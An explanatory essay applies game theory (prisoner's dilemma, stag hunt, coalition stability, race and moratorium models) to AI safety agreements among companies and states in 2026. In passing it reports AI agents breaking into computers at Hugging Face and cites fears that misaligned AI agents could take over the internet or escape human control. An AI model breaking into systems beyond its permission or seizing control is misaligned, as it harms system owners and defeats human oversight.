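# Why AI safety agreements among states, companies and militaries hold or collapse

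## The agreements, the parties and the basic concepts

An AI safety agreement is a promise between rivals to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, or to warn one another when something goes wrong. Governments, AI companies and armed forces have all begun to make such promises, including several in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind, who have a history of public feuds, each supported slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they all did so within nine hours. Before the end of the month, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, and six American companies had signed a safety accord at the White House.

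Most of these promises have no one to enforce them, and each party has more to gain from the others' restraint than from its own. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have examined what makes parties keep promises like these since the 1950s. Their usual cases include arms races, price-fixing cartels and pollution treaties, but much of their vocabulary also applies to AI. A coalition is a group of parties that coordinate their choices while others stay outside. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it.

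### What the parties promise

Slowing down is the promise that requires companies to give up the most. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, while a pause stops it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked only for pacing. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A company that slows down loses time, and it has little to spare. In a later essay, excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies (those that build models at or near the most capable level) are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported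 that Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. That delay uses up a good part of a lead of a few months.

A promise to share safety information does little to slow down the parties that make it. One example is the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two governments also planned a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. But a company that admits its model broke into somebody else's computers invites lawsuits and shows competitors something of how it runs its tests. OpenAI already faces a class action over a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

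The remaining kind of promise, to limit uses, rules out certain applications of AI without restricting its development. The non-binding declarations on military AI that dozens of states have endorsed are of this kind. States give up little by signing them, and outsiders can hardly check compliance, because the same model can plan a supply convoy or pick a target. Export controls on AI chips are related, since the supplier countries promise one another to refuse sales to a third party.

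Actual documents don't always fit one category. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that companies that signed the White House accord agreed to set up internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and to meet regularly about safety standards. A signatory could meet all of these commitments without slowing the training of its next model.

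### Who makes the promises

States are the only parties that can sign treaties. They can also compel the companies on their territory, but no one can compel a powerful state in the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. Their reason was that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

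Companies hold the models and know the most about what the models can do, but they also compete for revenue and answer to investors. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after a stock market debut that, as Ortutay noted, raised a record $81 billion. A company in that position has to keep its promise to slow down even though its new shareholders invested for growth.

Militaries buy from the same companies, and legislators often exempt them from the rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that serve only military or defence purposes. Enforcing an agreement would be awkward for governments because they would have to police their own militaries.

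### Why promises that suit everyone still fail

In a simple model, two companies each choose to slow down or race, and each company's result is scored from 0 to 4. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, with 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows down and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI, on the grounds that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat.

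Both companies racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. A company that switched to pacing while its rival raced would drop from 1 to 0. Both companies pacing is not an equilibrium, because either could move from 3 to 4 by racing, and a promise to pace, by itself, does not change that.

If two of the numbers are swapped, so that pacing together scores 4 and racing ahead of a pacing rival scores 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but may each run off after a hare. Both racing is still an equilibrium, but so is both pacing, and the only obstacle to pacing is each side's doubt about the other. A company that thinks its rival will pace with probability *p* expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so pacing is better only when *p* is above one half.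 Anything that raises *p* for everyone at once makes pacing more attractive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying the statement would help create common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate.

The AI companies could be playing either game, depending on what each thinks it would gain by getting ahead alone. If the prize is control of the market, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and an executive who takes that seriously may value a solo lead less than a shared slowdown, as in the other game. Public endorsements of a slowdown don't show which game it is, because in both games a company does better when its rival slows down, and so has a motive to praise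 slowing down whatever it intends to do itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point in a post that Berkowitz quotes, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. A delay that sets a company back is better evidence of intent. Anthropic's six-week delay is one example, and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report, includes another: OpenAI's disclosure that it stopped training and evaluating its strongest model for a time in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

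With more parties, the temptation is often to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Suppose that five companies can each spend 3 on safety research and publish it, and that each company's research is worth 1 to each of the five. If all contribute, each receives 5 and pays 3, for a net gain of 2. A company that stops contributing while the others continue receives 4 and pays nothing, for a net gain of 4. All five have this incentive to stop, so the research may never get done, although they would all be better off if they all did it.

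The two companies in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they play repeatedly and each paces until the other races, then races for good. Let δ be the value of the next round relative to the present one, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower if the companies are impatient or the game may end soon. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is worth at least as much as breaking it when δ is at least one third, which is not a demanding condition.

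The condition is harder to meet if cheating can be hidden. When the rival needs *k* rounds to notice, it becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.7, cheating leaves a player slightly worse off if it stays hidden for three rounds, but better off if it stays hidden for four. With AI, the game may also have a last round. If one company or country could turn a lead into a permanent advantage, for instance with AI that builds its own successors, its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it.

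A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once circumstances favour breaking it. Suppose a leading state and a following state will have 10 to share next year if they avoid a race, while racing now would leave each with 4. The leader offers an even split next year if the follower holds back today. But by next year the leader will be so far ahead that the follower could secure only 1 by contesting the split, so the leader will have no reason to give it more. The follower foresees this and races today. Both get 4, although the deal would have given each 5. This can happen even if neither state lies or miscalculates.

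An outside enforcer can solve all of these problems. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a court fines any company 2 for racing. Racing against a rival that paces now yields 2, less than the 3 from pacing, and racing against a rival that races yields −1, less than the 0 from pacing, so both companies pace. Game theorists call an agreement binding if an outside authority can enforce it like this. A government can make agreements binding for the companies under its jurisdiction, but no authority can do so for the United States and China. An agreement between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so is in its own interest.

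Lawyers use "binding" differently from game theorists. A treaty binds its parties in law even where no court could make a great power obey, so a legally binding agreement may still have to be self-enforcing to survive. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", but it is not binding in the game theorist's sense because, as Duball pointed out, the parties announced no way of enforcing it.

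### Two ways of studying an agreement

Cooperative coalition theory assumes that the members of a group can hold one another to a deal. Researchers use it to study which groups will form and how the members will divide the gains. Suppose three companies are considering pooling their safety tests. One alone gains nothing, any two together gain 8, and all three together gain 9. However the three split the 9, some pair will get a combined 6 or less. That pair would do better to leave and take 8, so the group of three falls apart even though it produces the most.

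Non-cooperative bargaining theory drops the assumption and models what each party does, move by move, when no one can enforce a promise. The outcome depends on details that the three-company example leaves out: who makes the first offer, what each party gets if the talks fail (its outside option), who grows stronger by waiting, and who can cheat unseen. Analysis of AI agreements has to rely more on this second approach because enforcement is scarce. The first is still useful for finding out whether a proposed group would be worth joining if everyone in it kept their word.

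### The agreements as of December 2026

The table gives the main recent promises, including those one company has made alone. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super intelligence" in the accord's title is President Trump's name for AI in general. Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's separate announcement about the incident channel.

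| Agreement or pledge | Date | Parties | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access for embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Anthropic alone | No |
| Channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI | 26 September 2026 | United States, China | No; separate statements, no treaty |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | 26 September 2026 (agreement to sign) | United States, China | Unsigned when announced |
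| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, with President Trump | No |
| Delay of the next training run by at least six weeks | 30 November 2026 | Anthropic alone | No |

A few checks show whether a promise of this kind will hold. They are best made in the order below, because a party that gains nothing from an agreement will not stay in it whatever the terms, and without terms there is nothing to verify.

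1. Does restraint leave each party better off than its outside option?
2. Would any member do better by leaving, and would any outsider do better by joining? If neither would, the coalition has internal and external stability.
3. Can the party in the lead and the party behind it both accept the terms, if necessary with a side payment such as money, chips or market access?
4. Would the others discover a secret advance (hidden development beyond what the agreement allows) within the response window, while they can still act before it becomes decisive?
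5. Does keeping the agreement still pay after one party has grown much stronger, or after another has withdrawn?

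## Working out whether restraint pays each party

A party gains from an agreement to hold back if it expects to do better under mutual restraint than without the agreement. An analyst can check this by estimating what the party gets in four situations: both sides hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. The estimates are guesses, but even rough ones are often enough to show which game the parties are playing and how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the answer.

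### Four payoffs and the game they make

In a simple example, two evenly matched states are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each assigns a value of 100 to winning safely and 20 to losing to a rival whose AI is safe, because the loser still gets some of the benefits. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, whoever causes it. If both hold back, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 60 on average. A 5% risk of catastrophe lowers that to 57.

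Now suppose a state that races alone always wins, but with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and the state that holds back gets 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both race, each is again equally likely to win, but the risk is 40%, so each gets 0.6 × 60 = 36. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculations for risks of 50% and 60%.

| What the state does | Risk 30% if one races, 40% if both do | Risk 50% if one races, 60% if both do |
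| --- | --- | --- |
| Races alone | 70 | 50 |
| Holds back, as does its rival | 57 | 57 |
| Races, as does its rival | 36 | 24 |
| Holds back alone | 14 | 10 |

At the lower risks, a state gets a higher payoff from racing than from holding back, whether its rival holds back (70 against 57) or races (36 against 14), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risks, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but if the rival holds back, the state gets 50 by racing and 57 by holding back too. The game is then a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The switch happens at a risk of 0.43, where racing alone yields exactly 57.

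A risk above 0.43 makes restraint possible but does not make it safe to choose. At risks of 50% and 60%, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects a payoff of 57*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from restraint and 50*p* + 24(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If the risks rise to 60% and 70%, *p* only has to be above about 0.37.

Fear of catastrophe does much less to stop a race that has already started. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) attributes this to a "cancellation effect", in which the shared risk reduces the value of joining and staying out by the same proportion. Suppose the rival is racing and the risk is *q* whatever the other state does. Joining the race is worth 60(1 − *q*) and staying out is worth 20(1 − *q*), so joining is worth three times as much at any risk below 100%. Tan concludes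 that even a serious accident, if it fell short of ruin, would not slow the racers down. The argument depends on the second racer adding little risk. In the example with a 50% risk from one racer, a state would do better to stay out if joining raised the risk above 83%.

The 0.43 threshold also depends on the other guesses. If losing is worth 0 instead of 20, restraint is an equilibrium only if the risk exceeds about 0.53. If catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0, a risk of 0.24 is enough. The threshold also depends heavily on how much better winning is than sharing, which the example sets at 100 against 60, a ratio of about 1.7. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns compliance checks built into AI chips, treats a ratio of up to 1.5 as reasonable. A state that valued territory and resources strictly by quantity would put the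 ratio between 2 and 10, and one that mainly wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. The threshold is 0.37 with a ratio of 1.5, but above 0.9 with a ratio of 10, so hardly any plausible fear of accidents would restrain a state with the higher ratio.

The example assumes that whoever races alone is sure to win. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, relax this. In their model the first country to build AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A cautious country facing a racer comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half, and any racing costs both countries *c* in shared risk. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

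(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a coordination game like the stag hunt when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what racing adds to the chance of coming first, multiplied by what coming first is worth. With *A* at 100 and *B* at 20, the shared cost has to exceed 40 if the cautious country never wins, but only 16 if it still wins three times in ten. So restraint that costs a party little of its chance of winning is much easier to keep up.

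When Abraham and colleagues let the race run over many rounds, income before the finish also matters. If racing brings in more of it, as it may for companies that sell each new model, the shared cost has to be higher to offset it. Other models of AI races share the basic pattern. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when risk is low, two companies can only race; when it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves; and when it is high, they can sustain pacing but not all-out racing.

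### The original race model

In all of these models, the parties decide whether to race. The models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumes a race and examines how careful the teams will be. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity.

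If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/μ. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or teams choose full safety if that is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be harmed by its own carelessness.

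If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore the better option whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead, so it takes almost no precautions when its lead is very small.

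The table applies the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper to teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1). The range of capability is twice the range of safety (μ = 2).

| Chance of disaster | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is more dangerous when teams know more and when there are more of them. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Reducing enmity lowers the risk substantially. With five teams that know nothing about capability, halving *e* cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

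The harmful knowledge in this model is about who is ahead. Agreements usually need some transparency, but checks for cheating are meant to show whether a rival is keeping its word. No team in the model has promised anything, so the result doesn't show whether that kind of knowledge would be harmful too. The model also uses a single number, enmity, for two different things. A low *e* can mean that teams hardly mind losing to one another, or that they mind a lot but fear a disaster far more.

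### A model of when a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the cost of a disaster a variable of its own. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for the sake of safety, and catastrophe can be far worse than losing. The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and resources.
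- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, falls on both states. It can exceed 1, which would mean that losing control is worse than a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead matters. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

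A racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Given a rival that pauses, a state does better to pause as well if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1

where *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The first term compares the prize with the risk, and the second measures how far racing shifts the odds. *P* is there because a state that will probably win anyway has little to gain by racing. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even though its rival is racing. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

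| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if *C* is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if *C* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the Trust world, which is a stag hunt. If *C* is above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance, which is Safe Harmony. Halving the certainty of the contest or cutting the winner's advantage by 30% roughly halves the threshold for a mutual pause.

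Agreement is harder when one side has a lead. With Δ at 0.2 and the other settings as in the top row, the frontrunner will pause whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4, since it expects to win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because the frontrunner's pause is its only real chance of winning. The fourth world, Subversion, is between those values, and there the laggard's chance improves as the frontrunner becomes more cautious. An agreement between unequal states has to satisfy the laggard, whose threshold rises as the gap widens.

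The model shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but it probably overstates how often. In the model, one state always wins, even when both pause, and a state that pauses and wins faces no risk. This describes a delay after which superintelligence arrives safely. A permanent ban would also mean giving up the prize, so it would probably need a higher *C*. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes it less certain who will win. They also assume that two states, each acting as a single decision-maker, choose once, and that the race ends with the first success.

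Roussel and colleagues' evidence that perceived *C* is rising is mostly statements and polls, such as the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause with more than 30,000 signatures, along with the AI safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. Signing a letter takes little effort, and founding a safety institute doesn't commit a government to slowing down. Roussel and colleagues themselves see limited room for a moratorium at present.

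### Parties that disagree about the risk

The 15% figure is a compromise between widely differing estimates. Roussel and colleagues put typical median forecasts of human extinction at around 5%, while in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad. The evidence is still inconclusive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

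This kind of disagreement can break an agreement that both sides want. In the worked example, suppose one state, the pessimist, puts the risks at 50% and 60%, while the other, the optimist, puts them at 30% and 40%. The pessimist is then playing a stag hunt and the optimist a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint, worth 57, to a mutual race, which the pessimist values at 24 and the optimist at 36. But the optimist expects 70 from racing alone, so it will break the agreement. The pessimist expects this and races too, because racing gets it 24 and holding back alone only 10. Keeping the optimist in the agreement would take a penalty for cheating, or a reward for staying, of at least 13.

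Two pessimists can also end up racing if neither knows that the other is a pessimist. Each needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. A state that sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is secretly an optimist will therefore race, even if it is wrong about the rival. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its actual state.

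An agreement can also stop holding by itself because one party's beliefs change. Two states might sign after a frightening accident, when both put the risk of racing alone at 50%. After a quiet year, one of them lowers its estimate to 40%. Racing alone is now worth 60 to that state, so the agreement no longer holds by itself, even though nobody has cheated and the technology has not changed. This is more likely with more parties, because one optimist is enough. If each of five companies has an independent one-in-five chance of putting the risk below the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 67%.

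Writers on AI agreements often set aside differences in how the parties see the risks and benefits. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see them alike, and list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that signatories rate the danger from AI about as highly as states rated nuclear war in the 1960s, on the grounds that they would not be negotiating otherwise. That is reasonable for states already negotiating, but it leaves out those that have yet to be persuaded. According to the same paper, the more a state fears AI, the less it is likely to care about preserving its sovereignty or about how well it can verify the deal.

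The disagreement was wide in September 2026. A day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the company leaders' concerns as overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest makes the disagreement harder to resolve, because an established company's warnings are weaker evidence if it would profit from rules that burden newcomers, even if the warnings are sincere.

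Amodei also cites China as a reason for limiting a slowdown. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he said that the United States can slow down only to the point where China would catch up. But his position and Trump's depend on different numbers in the example. Trump thinks the chance of catastrophe is low. Amodei thinks it is serious, but he also thinks that losing to an authoritarian state would be very bad, so the chance of catastrophe has to be higher before restraint is worthwhile. Evidence of dangerous behaviour by AI might change Trump's estimate, but it would do little to alter how bad Amodei thinks a Chinese victory would be.

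### The case for racing and the reply

People who favour racing see their situation as what game theorists call deadlock, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In deadlock, both sides would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement not to. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% whatever anyone does. Racing together is then worth 57, the same as holding back together. If delay does any harm, such as medicines arriving years later, racing together is better, so neither side would gain from an agreement to hold back.

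Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. Advocates of racing argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so the choice is who gets it first. Trump says "whoever wins AI wins" and argues that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion shortly after a public statement calling for a ban. On this view, a pause would give the lead to a government that might use it for surveillance at home and coercion abroad.

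In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before human-level AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that the pace itself is harmful, since competitors are already cutting corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and states that expect the winner to dominate have strong reasons to hide their progress.

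Rendall and colleagues answer the case for racing with three dangers. The first is that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. This matters even to someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Without mutual restraint, usually both sides race, not just one. China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into doing so.

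War is the second danger. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can, or hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time. Rendall and colleagues admit that a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is hard to imagine while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They expect the danger to grow if AI visibly begins to improve itself rapidly, and note that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to start.

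The third danger, that people lose control of the AI, does depend on the disputed risk estimate. But the case for racing makes a low estimate hard to defend. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the usual reason to race is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its owner could not control it, and a rival would have strong reason to fear it. Someone could instead argue that the technology will be less powerful. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, doubts that AI could defeat a well-prepared nuclear deterrent. If he is right, the winner gains a smaller advantage, which makes a pause easier to sustain in Roussel and colleagues' model.

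None of these replies makes it sensible to hold back alone while a capable rival races. In the worked example, that is the worst outcome at either level of risk. A leader can slow down by itself only for as long as its lead allows. Amodei estimates that the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, it could delay for some months without an agreement, but not for several years.

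## Checking who would join and who would stay

A party that gains from an agreement may gain more as a free rider. To tell whether a group would last, an analyst has to compare what each party gets as a member with what it would get as an outsider.

Economists worked out this comparison for cartels, groups of firms that produce less to push up the price. Firms outside a cartel sell at the higher price without cutting their own output. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) sets out the conditions for internal stability (no member would earn more by leaving) and external stability (no outsider would earn more by joining). Both conditions take into account that the price falls a little when a firm leaves and rises a little when one joins.

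In the model, outsiders always earn more than members, but a member of a small cartel can still lose by leaving, because its departure lowers the price. In one of the paper's examples, with ten firms, each firm earns 0.125 under competition and would earn 0.167 if all ten colluded. The only stable cartel has three members, which earn 0.1279 each, while the outsiders earn 0.1308 each. A member that left would earn 0.1275, and an outsider that joined would earn 0.1302, so no firm gains by switching.

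d’Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, but it may be too small to matter. In their example it has three members however many firms there are, and with ten firms it raises the price by only about 2%. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

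### Ten parties and a shared risk

The same test works for restraint. Suppose that each of ten parties would lose 5 by holding back, but would also give all ten, itself included, a benefit of 2. No party holds back alone, because it would lose 5 and gain only 2. A coalition holds back only if its members gain by doing so together, which takes at least three of them, since two would each lose 5 and gain only 4.

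| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 18 |

The stable group size is three. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop holding back and everyone gets 0, so all three stay. An outsider that joined them would get 3 instead of 6, so nobody joins. In any larger group, a member that leaves saves 5 and loses only 2, because the others carry on without it. A member of a group of four would therefore leave to get 6 instead of 3, and a member of the full group of ten would leave too. The total payoff, including outsiders, is 45 with the stable group and would be 150 with full cooperation.

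*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found the same problem in treaties that no third party can enforce, which achieve little when many countries share the resource. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the models that followed and reports that without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join, and never more than four under the cost and benefit functions that researchers use most. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calls the general tendency of coalitions to be either small or shallow the "small coalition paradox".

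Changing how much each party gives up by holding back in the ten-party example shows that the stable group is large only when a treaty adds little. If each gives up 19, even nine members would give up more than the 18 each got in return, so the group needs all ten. Nobody leaves, but each member gains only 1 overall. If each gives up 1, all ten hold back, but they would have done so without a treaty. For any amount between 2 and 20, the members of the stable group gain at most 2 each.

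### Enlarging the group

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of parties have joined. If the clause in the example requires all ten, a party that refuses to sign gets 0 instead of 18, so it signs and gets 15. But the other nine could each get 13 by going ahead without the holdout. That gives them a strong reason to drop the clause, and a party that expects them to do so will refuse to sign. The clause also gives a veto to any party that gains nothing from restraint. And if it governs only when the treaty takes effect, it doesn't stop members from leaving later, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

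A charge for leaving discourages members from quitting later. When Grabisch and colleagues added one to their model, larger coalitions became stable. In the ten-party example, a charge of 3 would keep all ten members from leaving a full coalition. It would not bring in a party that had never joined, and it might make a hesitant party warier of signing.

A penalty on all outsiders affects both whether parties join and whether they stay. Leaving a group of four or more gains a party 3, so a penalty of 3 makes the full group stable. A party that left would get 18 − 3 = 15, the same as if it had stayed, and with any larger penalty it would be worse off leaving.

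That calculation assumes a fixed penalty, but if each member imposes its own, a small group can't impose much. Suppose each member's penalty reduces each outsider's payoff by 0.4, and an outsider saves 3 by staying out. One outsider facing nine members loses 3.6, so it joins. An outsider facing three members loses only 1.2, which leaves it with 4.8, more than the 3 it would get by joining. The group is now stable at three and at ten. To get from three to ten, five more parties have to join at roughly the same time. The last two then join of their own accord, because an outsider facing eight members loses 3.2, more than it saves by staying out.

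The usual example of a successful trade penalty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It bars its parties from trading in those chemicals with countries outside it, and nearly every country eventually joined. But the cuts may also have been easy to make. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that most of them came before ratification, and cites a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that a trade penalty can hold a large group to a difficult commitment.

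Nordhaus tested costlier restraint by simulating a "climate club" among 15 regions. Members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, every region joined with a tariff of 2% or 3%, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and at medium tariffs the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with the $50 target. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from the tariff does not. With so few members, the club could impose only a small penalty.

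In Nordhaus's figures, when the other rich countries are members and the carbon price is $25, joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff but gains it $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff. The tariff therefore adds $52.3 billion to the incentive to join. Of this, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the harm of tariffs on the United States, and $36.7 billion comes from tariffs it imposes on countries still outside. That income disappears if those countries join too.

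These results also depend on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes a change in trade law that forbids retaliation, which outsiders would have to accept. Without that change, a small club risks retaliatory tariffs, according to Iverson (2024), who proposes an alternative that would require less of most countries. The United States and the European Union form a first tier that sets a high carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. The first tier has a reason to set a higher price because doing so raises the price required of everyone else. In Iverson's model, this achieves a third of the efficient reduction in emissions, four and a half times what countries would achieve without coordination.

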